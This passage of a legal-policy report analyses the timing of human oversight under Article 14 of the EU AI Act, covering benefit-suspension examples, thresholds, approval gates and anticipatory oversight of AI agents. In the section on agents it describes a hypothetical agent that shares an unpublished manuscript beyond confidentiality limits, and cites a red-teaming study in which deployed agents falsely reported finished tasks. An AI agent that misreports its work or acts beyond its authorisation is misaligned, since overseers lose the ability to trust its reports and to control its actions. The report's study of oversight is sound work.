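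If nobody notices the harm, R never ends. People do not always know that an automated system has made a decision about them, as the EDPS points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), so they may never complain. The agency can be unaware too. In the example, it finds 120 errors among 10,000 suspensions and may conclude that its system is wrong 1.2% of the time, when the real figure is 2%. By planting errors, the agency could discover that officials miss four in ten. The EDPS checklist also recommends sampling different outcomes, including positive and negative ones, which could uncover errors in cases nobody has challenged.

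Delay can also cause harm, and the €490,000 does not include all of it. In the California case, the man kept receiving food benefits while he waited for his hearing, but acknowledged that he might have to repay them if the county was right. The hearing found that the county was right. Recovering the money reduces what a hold costs the public, but leaves people owing money they may have already spent on food.

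Reviews of new applications do more direct harm. Chohlas-Wood warns that checks before payment could slow approvals and burden applicants with requests for more documents. The simulation measures neither effect. Suppose the 10,000 outputs in the example were approvals instead of suspensions, again with 2% of them wrong. A five-day hold would keep 9,800 eligible households waiting for money they need. A household that had already gone 18 days without support would suffer the irreversible loss because of the hold.

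## What the wording of Article 14 says about timing

In the example with 10,000 benefit suspensions, a review on day 14 spared as many households an irreversible loss as a five-day hold did, but only after they had gone two weeks without money. Whether an agency could rely on the later review alone depends on what "effectively" means in Article 14. The EU's courts interpret a provision by its wording, context and purpose, which do not all support the same reading here.

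The Act exists in 24 equally authentic languages, so an argument that depends on one English verb may fail in another version. For example, Griesel and Matschak (2025) point out in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* that the German text of the Commission's original proposal used a word for the overseers that could also have covered companies.

### The wording that favours intervention before harm

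Paragraph 1 requires that people can effectively oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". This defines the part of a system's life during which oversight must be possible, but not how soon after an individual output someone must be able to act. The pre-harm reading takes the phrase to mean that an overseer must be able to step in while the system is running, before the harm occurs. But the period of use can last for years. An official who in March corrects a suspension from February is still acting within that period, even though the family lost its money weeks earlier.

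Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks. "Prevent" gives more support to the reading that oversight must come before harm, since nobody can prevent what has already happened. However, the paragraph refers to risks rather than harm, and a review after one person has been harmed can still prevent risks to others. If officials find a fault in the first week's suspensions and act on it, they remove that risk for everyone whose claim is due for assessment in the second week.

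The end of paragraph 2 also supports the pre-harm reading. It says oversight should deal in particular with risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", such as the Act's rules on data quality and accuracy. The legislators therefore wanted overseers to catch errors that good data and testing had missed. If overseers can act only after the harm, very little else can prevent those errors from hurting people.

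Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, and most of these powers are useful only for a limited time. The table applies them to one claim in a system that flags benefit recipients for suspension.

| Power in paragraph 4 | Last moment at which it helps this claimant |
|---|---|
| Decide not to use the system | Before it assesses the claim |
| Disregard the output | Before a person or another program acts on the flag |
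| Override the output | Usually before the suspension takes effect |
| Reverse the output | Possibly after the suspension has taken effect |
| Stop the system | Before the suspension takes effect |

The first four powers come from paragraph 4(d), which in the text published by the European Commission applies "in any particular situation". An agency that relies only on a monthly sample has a problem, because its officials can't use these powers on claims outside the sample. The word "or" joins the powers, and in ordinary English a person who is able to walk or take the bus to work has both options. On that reading, officials must have all four powers, though a provider might argue that the ability to reverse an output is enough.

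The power to stop the system, in paragraph 4(e), is also useful only while there is still something to interrupt. A worker who stops a robot arm can prevent an injury. But if software has sent 10,000 suspensions to the payment system within a second, the stop button may work and still help none of those households. The provider would have met the literal requirement of paragraph 4(e), but would need another measure to make the oversight effective.

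The legislators considered cases in which human intervention is itself dangerous. Griesel and Matschak give the example of a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation, where switching it off could be fatal. The final text therefore requires the system to come to a halt "in a safe state". The European Parliament also wanted to exclude interference that would increase the risks or impair the system's performance. That exception was dropped during the negotiations, which Griesel and Matschak regret.

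The absence of Parliament's exception matters for systems designed to stop humans from intervening. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) says that some aircraft manufacturers let the automated flight system override the pilot, to prevent human error, while others let the pilot override the system. Laux thought the first design was harder to reconcile with paragraph 4, but possibly acceptable for some steps in a complex system, especially if Parliament's exception became law. Without that exception, a manufacturer would have to rely on the more general language about proportionality.

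### The wording that favours a mix of measures

The lifecycle reading starts with the word "minimise" in "prevent or minimise". An agency that restores a payment after two weeks instead of four has made the harm less severe, and in that sense has reduced the risk. But to minimise a risk, the agency must reduce it to the lowest level it can reasonably achieve. And if a provider could always choose to minimise a risk that it could have prevented, the word "prevent" would have no function. The more natural interpretation is that providers and deployers should prevent the risks they can and minimise the rest. A later review is then acceptable for harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented, and the remaining dispute is about which preventive measures were reasonable, given their cost.

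The word "reverse" in paragraph 4(d) supports the lifecycle reading more than any other word. "Disregard" and "override" already cover an output that no one has acted on, so "reverse" adds little unless it also covers outputs that have taken effect. The legislators evidently saw undoing a decision as part of oversight, but that does not make it sufficient, just as a law that requires cars to have brakes and airbags does not permit a car with only airbags. Paragraph 4(d) also refers to reversing the output, which does not necessarily reverse its effects. For example, if a flag leads to an eviction, an official who withdraws the flag a month later does not undo the eviction.

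Paragraph 3 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This implies a range of acceptable arrangements, and supporters of the lifecycle reading can argue that later review falls within it. Griesel and Matschak think the range is much narrower. Because every system under Article 14 is high-risk, they expect the demands on oversight to be high in general, and they think those demands would have to rise with the degree of automation. On that view, proportionality leaves the fewest options for systems that suspend payments on their own, whose providers are probably the most eager to rely on later review.

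Paragraph 4 adds that overseers must have the listed powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, conclude that not every high-risk system will need every measure in full, depending on the case. This is a difficulty for the pre-harm reading, because it means the powers in the table can't be treated as a fixed minimum. A provider of CV-sorting software could argue, for instance, that its customers need a way to disregard a ranking much more than they need an emergency stop.

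However, the proportionality qualification is in paragraph 4, not in paragraph 1, where the word "effectively" appears. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness under paragraph 1 as a minimum that the measures must meet. The drafting history fits this view. According to Griesel and Matschak, Parliament proposed to put proportionality into paragraph 1, but the negotiators moved much of that language to paragraph 3. A provider can therefore argue that a particular power is disproportionate for its system, but it can't easily argue that effective oversight is disproportionate.

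Laux reports that Parliament also wanted paragraph 1 to make a thorough investigation possible after an incident. The final text has no such phrase. The deletion is only weak evidence that the legislators did not want investigations after the event to count as oversight, because they may equally have thought that the Act's rules on record-keeping and incidents already covered them.

### Recital 73

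Supporters of either reading can cite recital 73. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it can't create a duty that the article doesn't contain.

The opening of the recital favours the lifecycle reading. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a system's design must let people oversee how it works, keep its use within the intended purpose and make sure that its "impacts are addressed over the system's lifecycle". An impact has to exist before anyone can address it, so this plainly includes work after an output has taken effect.

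A later sentence supports the reading that oversight must happen before harm occurs. It says the system should help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene in order to avoid negative consequences or risks", and an overseer can't avoid a consequence that has already occurred. The word "when" also leaves the moment of intervention to the overseer's judgment, which she can use only if the system gives her more than one moment to choose from. An official whose only task is an audit on the first of each month doesn't have that choice.

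The words "as appropriate" qualify the sentence, so it does not settle the matter for every system. But the two passages are consistent. Overseers should be able to avoid bad consequences where possible, and someone should deal with those that occur anyway. A provider that offers only later review can cite the passage on dealing with consequences, but it has no good argument that it satisfies the passage on avoiding them.

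### The two-person rule and the rest of the Act

Paragraph 5 requires two people to verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Since legislators made this requirement explicit, one can argue that they presumably did not want to require human action before a decision takes effect where the text doesn't say so.

If Article 14 already required a human to approve every output of every high-risk system before it took effect, paragraph 5 would add little beyond requiring a second person. A provider can therefore be fairly confident that the general rule does not always require such prior approval.

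But the pre-harm reading does not depend on that claim. It requires only that a human be able to intervene before harm occurs, which a person can do without having to approve anything. An official who can cancel any suspension during a five-day hold meets this requirement, even though the suspensions go ahead if she does nothing. In the terms used earlier, paragraph 5 requires a gate, while a switch is usually enough for the pre-harm reading. The legislators required a gate for one group of systems, but that is little evidence of whether they expected a switch for the others.

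The wording of paragraph 5 is also a reason not to read too much into the contrast. The two-person check applies "in addition" to the ordinary measures, and recital 73 describes it as an enhanced requirement, justified by the serious consequences of a false match. Both expressions imply that ordinary oversight already does something, without specifying what. Where national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate, as it may for certain police uses, the rest of Article 14 still applies. It would be odd if the police could then satisfy those rules with a review only after they have detained the wrong person.

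A second contextual argument for the pre-harm reading is that the Act has a separate chapter on what happens after a system reaches the market. That chapter covers monitoring by providers, serious incidents and remedies, including the right to an explanation in Article 86. If review after the event were enough to satisfy Article 14, the article might seem to add little to that chapter.

This argument is weaker than it looks because these rules mostly involve different people. Post-market monitoring is the provider's duty, whereas Article 14 equips the deployer's staff, who can correct individual decisions. The rules also support each other. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) notes that a provider's monitoring under Article 72 can collect information from deployers on how well the oversight measures work, so that the provider can adapt them. The paper also connects Article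 14 with the Article 9 duty to manage risks in a continuous, repeated process. If risk management continues while the system is in use, it is hard to see why oversight should be limited to the time before each decision takes effect.

### Whether anyone can act in time

The main reply to the lifecycle reading rests on the purpose of Article 14, which is to prevent or minimise risks. If the agency in the earlier example reviews suspensions only on day 30, its oversight comes too late to prevent or minimise the harm to a household that loses its home on day 21.

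Sterz and colleagues offer some support for this reply. They define the effectiveness of oversight by its ability to reduce risk, and derive four conditions from that:

- The overseer has enough causal power over the system or its effects.
- She knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- She has control over her own actions, which means, for example, that she can stay attentive.
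- Her intentions fit the role.

Causal power is the condition most relevant to timing. An observer who can only watch a risk materialise is not an effective overseer, and neither is someone whose stop button does not work or who has only a split second to override an output. An official who first sees a suspension on day 30 is in much the same position as that observer when it comes to the eviction on day 21. However, she still has causal power over the payments from day 30 onwards, and Sterz and colleagues include reversing faulty decisions in their description of human oversight. Their conditions set no deadline, so they should not be counted as supporters of the pre-harm reading.

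Supporters of the lifecycle reading can answer the reply in three ways. First, someone may have acted in time without looking at the individual case, for example by setting a limit that keeps the system from suspending payments to any household with small children. Second, later review prevents harm to other people, since a reviewer who finds the fault on day 30 protects everyone in the next batch. Third, much harm is reversible, and a claimant who is repaid promptly may suffer little more than an unpleasant week.

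The answer about different people is the least convincing. It suits product safety law, on which the Act is partly modelled, where a manufacturer may learn from the first accidents and recall the product. But Article 14 also protects fundamental rights, which belong to individuals. If an agency wrongly suspends a claimant, it is a weak defence that her case helped the agency treat others correctly. The answers about limits and reversible harm are better, but they depend on the system. A limit protects people only from the errors its designer foresaw, and harm has to be shown to be reversible for the people actually affected, including those without savings.

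The purposive argument therefore rules out less than the pre-harm reading claims. It is a strong objection to using later review as the only safeguard where serious harm can occur before that review. But it does not show that a human must be able to stop every output of a system whose mistakes an agency can quickly and fully repair.

### What legal scholars say about timing

Scholars have noticed the gap in the text, but most of those discussed here do not choose between the two readings. Several wrote about drafts of the Act, so their comments do not always fit the final wording.

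Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, asks when oversight should take place, what people should oversee and who should do it. She finds unclear points and gaps in the Commission's proposal, and warns against trusting providers too much to secure the infrastructure for oversight. Pointing out a gap does not commit her to either way of filling it. Her warning also applies to timing, because the provider decides whether to build in a hold.

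Laux observes that the proposed AI Act does not clarify when oversight is required, and that one might intuitively connect it with a system's operation rather than its development. But systems often change during use, because developers retrain them or incorporate feedback from users. He therefore suggests leaving Article 14's temporal scope open in principle, so that it includes all major stages of a system's life.

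Laux distinguishes two roles for overseers. "First-degree" overseers can influence the initial decision, like a judge who considers a risk score before ruling. "Second-degree" overseers correct decisions afterwards, for example by checking the system's logs. He treats both as human oversight, which is close to the lifecycle reading, but this does not imply that later correction alone satisfies Article 14. Laux also reads paragraphs 4(d) and 4(e) as suggesting that, at least for high-risk systems, humans must have ultimate authority over outcomes and be able to override the AI.

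Griesel and Matschak come closest to answering whether a human must validate an output before it takes effect. They compared the provisional agreement of early 2024 with the forms of oversight in the 2020 White Paper, and concluded that such validation does not seem necessary. They say it is still open whether real-time oversight is necessary or depends on the individual system. They also think the legislators missed a chance to set specific rules on the frequency and scope of human involvement in certain sectors.

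They argue that oversight under Article 14 begins at the design stage, because that is when the provider has to plan most of the measures, and logically ends with the stop button, since there is nothing left to oversee once the system is off. After that comes an analysis of the error, based on the system's records. This does not rule out reviewing past decisions while the system keeps running, which is the usual situation in a benefits agency.

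In their discussion of the final Act, Corrêa and colleagues find the phrase about the period of use not very helpful on its own. They infer from Article 14 as a whole that oversight should be a continuous cycle from first use until shutdown, since nobody can monitor or halt a system that is open to oversight only now and then. They find it unclear how long a human intervention should last and what should trigger it.

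Corrêa and colleagues are more concerned with whether overseers have enough time than with whether they act before harm. An overseer who is given a few seconds per case may be there only for show, and they criticise the Act for not requiring sufficient time. They also show how a provider's design can stop a deployer from choosing when oversight happens. A deployer may want its staff to judge a case before they see the AI's output, so that the output does not sway them, but it can't arrange this if the software displays the output first. They therefore want providers to build flexible interfaces, and deployers to set out in protocols when their staff should act and for how long. They take no position on whether later review alone can be enough.

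### Official guidance

The clearest official statement on timing is in a guide to Article 14 by AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI, which grew out of a pilot project with companies. For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even if the volume of actions is high. It does not particularly recommend letting the system act and having a human intervene afterwards, because the effect on people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

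The guide applies this to two invented cases. In one, a system proposes doses for a patient's insulin pump, and a doctor must validate or adjust each dose before the patient receives it, because a wrong dose could endanger the patient. In the other, a system proposes how much aid a family should get, and a public official must validate each amount, partly because of the decision's effect on the family and partly because the decision isn't urgent. The second reason also applies to other cases, since a provider has little excuse for letting a decision take effect before a person has reviewed it if waiting would harm no one.

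AESIA's advice is based on the same concern as the pre-harm reading, that some effects are hard to reverse, but it goes further by recommending approval and not just the ability to intervene. The guide uses "human-on-the-loop" for intervention after the fact, which leaves out the intermediate option of an official who watches the queue and can cancel a suspension before it takes effect. AESIA advises against later review as the normal arrangement for high-risk systems, but does not describe it as unlawful. The deployer chooses the level of autonomy, and if it chooses intervention after the fact, a human must be able to reverse the action.

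The guide is not binding. The latest revision found for this report dates from 10 December 2025, before the Digital Omnibus became law, and the agency said it would update the guide once the Omnibus was approved.

The EDPS paper of 2025, discussed earlier, is less specific and does not set a legal minimum for timing under Article 14.

European standards could have more practical effect, because under the Act, if a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, deals with logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA listed it as still under development in December 2025, so it could not yet give providers that presumption. Sterz and colleagues point out that even with the presumption, a court would still have to examine whether the measures are effective under paragraph 1, and that a standard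 based on such vague wording may not withstand that examination.

International standards bodies have published some material, but it offers little help with timing. Laux reports that the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24368 calls for a qualified human in the loop to authorise automated decisions in high-risk systems. Read literally, this would require a person to approve decisions before they take effect. However, the report is an overview of ethical and societal concerns, and Laux found that none of the AI standards published by August 2023 explained how to make oversight effective.

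As of May 2026, the European Commission had not yet issued its guidance on the high-risk duties (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The guidance may matter a great deal in practice, even though it will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national market surveillance authorities to follow the Commission's approach to classification, and they may well do the same for oversight.

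The short summary above the text of Article 14 on the European Commission's website is not a reliable guide to timing. It mentions minimising risks and overriding the system, but it omits "preventing" risks, the wording that best supports oversight before a decision, and "reversing" the output, the wording that best supports oversight afterwards. The Commission also notes that its summaries are not legally binding.

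### The courts

The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no provider can yet be in breach of Article 14, and no court has ruled on a breach. Sterz and colleagues expect defining effectiveness to be one of the courts' key tasks when such cases arise.

Judgments under other EU laws give some indication of when oversight must happen. Corrêa and colleagues discuss a case on the automated screening of air passengers, in which the Court of Justice required member states to give the officials who review individual matches clear and precise rules. They also discuss the Schufa case, on credit scoring, and take from it the principle that human involvement must be significant and able to influence the outcome. A reviewer who becomes involved after the outcome can't influence the initial decision but may still be able to change it. Both cases concerned rules on personal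 data, and neither established the point by which an overseer must be able to act under the AI Act.

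## Setting limits and approving deployment before use

A high-risk system may produce thousands of outputs that no official reads. People control those outputs only through their earlier decisions to use the system and set its limits. Such control, exercised before the system produces an output, is called ex ante oversight. Whether it counts as oversight under Article 14 is debatable, because setting a limit can look like ordinary engineering.

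### Approving the deployment

The first decision is whether to use the system at all, and for what. A welfare agency that buys software to assess benefit applications could let it grant benefits but not refuse them, or use it only for renewals. The agency can also limit what the software does. For example, a cap of 50 refusals a day would stop a fault from reaching thousands of households overnight, though it would not prevent individual errors.

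Before approving the deployment, the agency can test its staff as well as the software. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. In one example, the system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income, and the official has to notice and correct it. AESIA restricts this mode to test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. If officials miss half of the planted errors, the agency learns that it can't rely on their checks, and it can narrow the permitted uses or postpone the launch.

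Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. In the version adopted in 2024, this applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for most systems listed in Annex III. It also applies to companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that sorts CVs with AI is generally exempt. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups are likely to be affected and how the system could harm them. It must also describe its human oversight measures and what it will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The Digital Omnibus amended the article in 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the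 Act.

In the assessment, a deployer has to write down when its staff will act, while there is still time to change the plan. An agency that intends to review suspensions on day 30 would have to record this next to the risk that a household loses its home on day 21. But the 2024 text does not specify which arrangements are good enough. The deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results but does not need its permission to start.

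### Moving a cut-off

Many systems give each case a score, and someone decides which scores lead to which result. Suppose the agency tests its software on 10,000 past applications, and officials have already established that 8,000 of the applicants were eligible (these numbers are invented). A higher score means a higher estimated chance that the applicant is eligible.

| Score | Eligible | Not eligible |
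|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 80 | 920 |
| 20–39 | 240 | 560 |
| 40–59 | 680 | 320 |
| 60–79 | 2,000 | 150 |
| 80–100 | 5,000 | 50 |

With a single cut-off, the software refuses everyone below it and approves everyone else. With two cut-offs, it sends the cases in between to officials. The next table compares several rules, assuming that officials decide 90% of their cases correctly.

| Rule | Cases sent to people | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals |
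|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse below 20, approve the rest | 0 | 80 | 1,080 |
| Refuse below 40, approve the rest | 0 | 320 | 520 |
| Refuse below 60, approve the rest | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Refuse below 40, people decide 40–59 | 1,000 | 388 | 232 |
| Refuse below 20, people decide 20–59 | 1,800 | 172 | 288 |
| No automatic refusals, people decide everything below 60 | 2,800 | 100 | 380 |

With a single cut-off, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 20 reduces wrong refusals from 1,000 to 80 but raises wrong approvals from 200 to 1,080. If officials decide the 1,800 cases with scores from 20 to 59, where the software is least reliable, total errors fall to 460, compared with 840 for the best single cut-off.

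If officials also take over the 1,000 cases with scores below 20, the total number of errors rises by 20, with 72 fewer wrong refusals but 92 more wrong approvals. The software gets 8% of these cases wrong, compared with 10% for officials. At 5 minutes per file, the extra cases would also take one official about two weeks. The agency might still prefer this rule, since a wrong refusal can leave a family without food and a wrong approval mostly costs money. Whoever configures the software should not decide how many wrong approvals are acceptable to avoid one wrong refusal, because that is a political question.

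The agency also has to know what a score means. In this test, 93% of the applicants with scores from 60 to 79 were eligible, so a score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of being eligible. If the system reports its own confidence, the agency can send cases below a certain confidence level to officials, but it has to check these figures against real outcomes too. The software will still make some errors with high confidence, as it did for the 80 eligible applicants with the lowest scores. If many of these applicants are self-employed people with irregular incomes, the agency could send every self-employed applicant to an official, whatever the score.

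A manager who lets the software refuse everyone below 20 knows that it will refuse about 80 eligible households without anyone reading their files, but she doesn't know which ones. On the pre-harm reading, this is a serious defect unless someone can still stop a refusal before it does harm. The rule without automatic refusals avoids this problem because the software can only approve, and every refusal goes through an official. The thresholds therefore also determine who gets a human decision before the outcome takes effect.

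A threshold can also become wrong without anyone changing it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another watches for deterioration afterwards. The second system uses the first one's rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm. If the first provider updates its model, the meaning of the ratings changes, and the second system's alarms may become less reliable. The hospital would have to check the alarm thresholds after each update to the risk model, even one that improves it.

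### Limits for AI agents

A cut-off works well when each case ends in one decision. But an AI agent, which plans and carries out actions towards a goal, may take hundreds of small steps with no obvious point at which to stop and check. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people who use such agents need to exercise much of their control in advance.

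In their example, the head of a research group lets an agent manage her professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each one, she would lose the time she hoped to save. But if she only reviewed overall patterns periodically, she could catch mistakes too late.

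In one scenario, the agent has a good reason for every meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. But over a week, it disproportionately turns down students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. In another scenario, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people. Each has a plausible reason to see it, but together they are far more people than her confidentiality rules allow.

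Baum and colleagues want her to write a "normative agenda", an explicit statement of the conditions under which she delegates the work. It has four kinds of content:

- **Purposes** are what the agent should pursue, and which aim comes first when they conflict.
- **Authorisation boundaries** define which actions, tools, data and contacts are off limits. She might forbid the agent to send unpublished work to anyone outside the group.
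- **Considerations** are the values and commitments that matter when no rule settles the case, such as her duty to mentor students.
- **Escalation triggers** are the conditions under which the agent must hand the matter back to her, such as high uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or a drift in the overall pattern.

The escalation triggers serve the same purpose as the middle band of scores in the benefits example. They also connect the agenda to ordinary oversight, which Baum and colleagues want to supplement, not replace. But a trigger works only if something detects its condition. In the student example, no single refusal looks uncertain or important, so the agent would have alerted her only if a trigger counted refusals by type of sender. To set that trigger, she would have had to foresee the problem.

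This is why the agenda needs regular revision. Baum and colleagues describe a cycle of three phases. In the specification phase, the researcher writes the agenda and may test it in a simulation before runtime. During runtime, the agent acts within the agenda. In the inspection phase, she compares what the agent did with what she wanted and revises the agenda. She might see from the pattern of refused students that she has a commitment she never wrote down, and she could then require the agent to ask before it declines a student. The cycle can run at several speeds, from a check within a session to a broad review when her job changes.

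The cycle places three demands on the design of the system:

- **Articulability** means that the system can represent the agenda as reasons that have exceptions and can outweigh one another. A flat list of rules is not enough, since permission to decline a journalist might not apply when the journalist is also an old collaborator.
- **Inspectability** means that the researcher can compare the agent's actions with the agenda, including patterns across many actions. A million machine-readable justifications would fail this demand if no human could read them.
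- **Modifiability** means that her revisions reach the agent reliably and quickly enough for the next inspection to show their effect, without a full retraining each time.

Baum and colleagues also distinguish four ways in which the arrangement can fail, and say who has to answer for each.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The person who set it |
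| Translation | The system does not turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent does not keep to the agenda while it runs | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the agent's actions with the agenda | The person who set it, or the provider if the design makes inspection impossible |

Sometimes harm occurs even though the agenda was reasonable and everyone was careful. Baum and colleagues think the researcher must still explain and justify herself to the people affected, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. They distinguish this duty from blame and leave open who has to pay compensation.

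### The link to Article 14(4) and the case for waiting

The secretary agent would probably not be high-risk under the Act, but Baum and colleagues also apply the scheme to agents that are. They match inspectability to paragraph 4(a) of Article 14, on understanding and monitoring the system, and articulability to 4(c), on interpreting its output. They match modifiability, together with safeguards such as automatic hand-offs to a human, to 4(d) and 4(e), on overriding the output and stopping the system.

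The match with 4(d) is the weakest, because 4(d) covers power over an output "in any particular situation" and a revised agenda changes what the agent does later. A hand-off gives the researcher that power, but only for the messages that reach her. Baum and colleagues also match nothing to 4(b), on automation bias. This gap is significant because someone who inspects an agent's records may trust the agent's own justifications too readily.

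Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and the three demands cannot yet be met, organisations should postpone deployment rather than accept weaker oversight. They think current systems probably do not meet the demands. As evidence, they cite a red-teaming study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make deployed agents fail and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that they had completed a task when they had not, and an inspector who relied on such a report would miss the failure.

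This is a moral conclusion, and Baum and colleagues leave open whether deploying such an agent would also breach Article 14. They expect the answer to vary by case, because paragraph 3 ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context. For instance, an agent that only drafts letters for an official to check and send may need much less oversight than one that closes benefit claims by itself.

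The scheme also has a narrower scope than its conclusion suggests. Baum and colleagues developed it for a single person who supervises one or more agents, and they say it needs further work before it applies to an institution. But most deployers of high-risk systems are institutions. In a welfare agency, a lawyer may set the limits, a caseworker may read the logs and a contractor may change the settings, so it is less clear who is responsible when the agenda proves incomplete.

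### Oversight or only design

Thresholds and agendas arguably belong to risk management, which the Act regulates separately. Article 14 is particularly concerned with risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, and a fixed limit can't address the errors it lets through.

One answer to this objection is that paragraph 3 provides for oversight measures that the provider has "identified and built, when technically feasible, into the high-risk AI system" before it reaches the market. Under Recital 73, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Limits can therefore be part of oversight. However, the same sentence of the recital also requires the system to be responsive to the human operator, which suggests that limits alone are not enough. The built-in measures in paragraph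 3 could also be tools for the overseer, such as a stop button, rather than limits.

In Baum and Laux's taxonomy, setting constraints in advance counts as human involvement in a running system only if the constraints target a process in live operation, they are aimed at a specific deployment, and people can inspect the results and revise the constraints. The last condition is the most important. Baum and Laux regard a choice as design if nobody can revisit it during the system's life.

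By this test, the driver in their car example has some control over emergency braking if she can adjust its sensitivity. A cut-off for granting benefits that the provider has fixed in the software counts only as design, but it could become a form of oversight if a named official receives monthly figures on wrong refusals and can change the cut-off. The test is stricter than the Commission's 2020 White Paper, which counted a driverless car's programmed stop in poor visibility as human oversight without requiring that anyone be able to change it later.

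Passing the test does not make the oversight effective. Revising the cut-off in March does not help the households that the software wrongly refused in February. Under the lifecycle reading, a revisable cut-off can be one part of an adequate mix of oversight measures, but the pre-harm reading requires the limit itself to prevent the harm or send the case to someone who can.

Written limits may also create an illusion of control, an objection Baum and colleagues raise against their own proposal. An organisation could produce agendas, inspection records and revision histories that satisfy a regulator without affecting what the system does. Baum and colleagues reply that their design demands help to distinguish a real agenda from a compliance document and a real inspection from mere record-keeping, and that the person in charge remains answerable even if she has completed all the paperwork.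 They concede that none of this prevents the illusion, but say it makes the illusion easier to recognise.

Baum and colleagues say that a system follows an agenda only if its behaviour changes when the agenda changes. An auditor could therefore alter a limit in a test environment and see whether the outputs change. She could also look at what happened after past inspections. If an agency has filed twelve monthly reports and never moved a threshold, she should ask whether anyone read them. Inspection, which Baum and colleagues consider non-negotiable, also takes staff time, so an agency that adopts the scheme to save on caseworkers may still need some of them to read logs.

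### When reconfiguration makes a deployer the provider

An agency that revises its limits may take on new legal duties. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it makes a "substantial modification" to the system and the system remains high-risk. The same happens if the deployer changes the purpose of an AI system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The agency would then have to ensure that the system's design allows effective oversight under Article 14, instead of relying on the seller to do so.

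The original provider then no longer has a provider's responsibility for that specific system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. The Digital Omnibus specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help in this way if it has clearly ruled out changing its AI system into a high-risk one.

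Schnurr explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The conformity assessment checks that a system meets those requirements, and a substantially modified system needs a new one. Schnurr's paper appeared in a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how "substantial" is defined.

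One of Schnurr's examples is a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. It is much less clear whether the modification is substantial if the HR department only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings, which changes no code but may change the risks. His list of changes that could affect compliance includes new safety thresholds and different human oversight arrangements. In June 2026, the Commission's guidelines on the question were still pending.

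By Baum and Laux's test, limits count as oversight only if people can revise them, but a revision that goes too far could turn the deployer into a provider. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda for an agent could have the same effect. Changes that only send more cases to people are probably the safest. Schnurr points to the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which treats a modified product as new only if, among other conditions, the modification changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

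Providers can remove much of the uncertainty by including a range of settings in the initial assessment. In the benefits example, the provider could assess the software with the cut-off for automatic refusals set anywhere from 0 to 30. The agency could then lower its cut-off from 20 to 0, leaving every refusal to officials, without becoming the provider. If the agency raised the cut-off to 60, the software would wrongly refuse 1,000 eligible households. That setting would be outside the assessed range, so the agency might have to take over the provider's duties.

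## Human approval before an output takes effect

In the benefits example, the agency's thresholds sent between 1,000 and 2,800 of the 10,000 cases to officials. With an approval gate, no refusal can go out until an official has confirmed it. She can stop a mistaken refusal from reaching the applicant, but only if she catches the mistake.

### How an approval gate works

The system produces an output, such as a proposal to refuse an application, and the software holds it until an official approves it. Without that hold, the output would take effect unless the official vetoed it.

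An official then examines the case. If her screen shows only the proposal and a score, she can check whether the proposal matches the score, but not whether the system used the applicant's correct income. To find that kind of error, she needs the documents the score is based on, and she may also need to call the applicant.

The reviewer can confirm the proposal, change it or refuse it. Refusing it does not necessarily help the applicant, because someone whose file keeps going back for another assessment gets no money either. The agency has to settle in advance whether a refusal means that it grants the benefit or reassesses the file. The software should also record who decided, when, and what she changed.

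Canadian rules require a human to make the final decision in federal agencies' higher-impact cases. The AI Act has no such general requirement for high-risk systems. Its only express requirements for human approval before an output takes effect concern remote biometric identification.

### Two people for each biometric match

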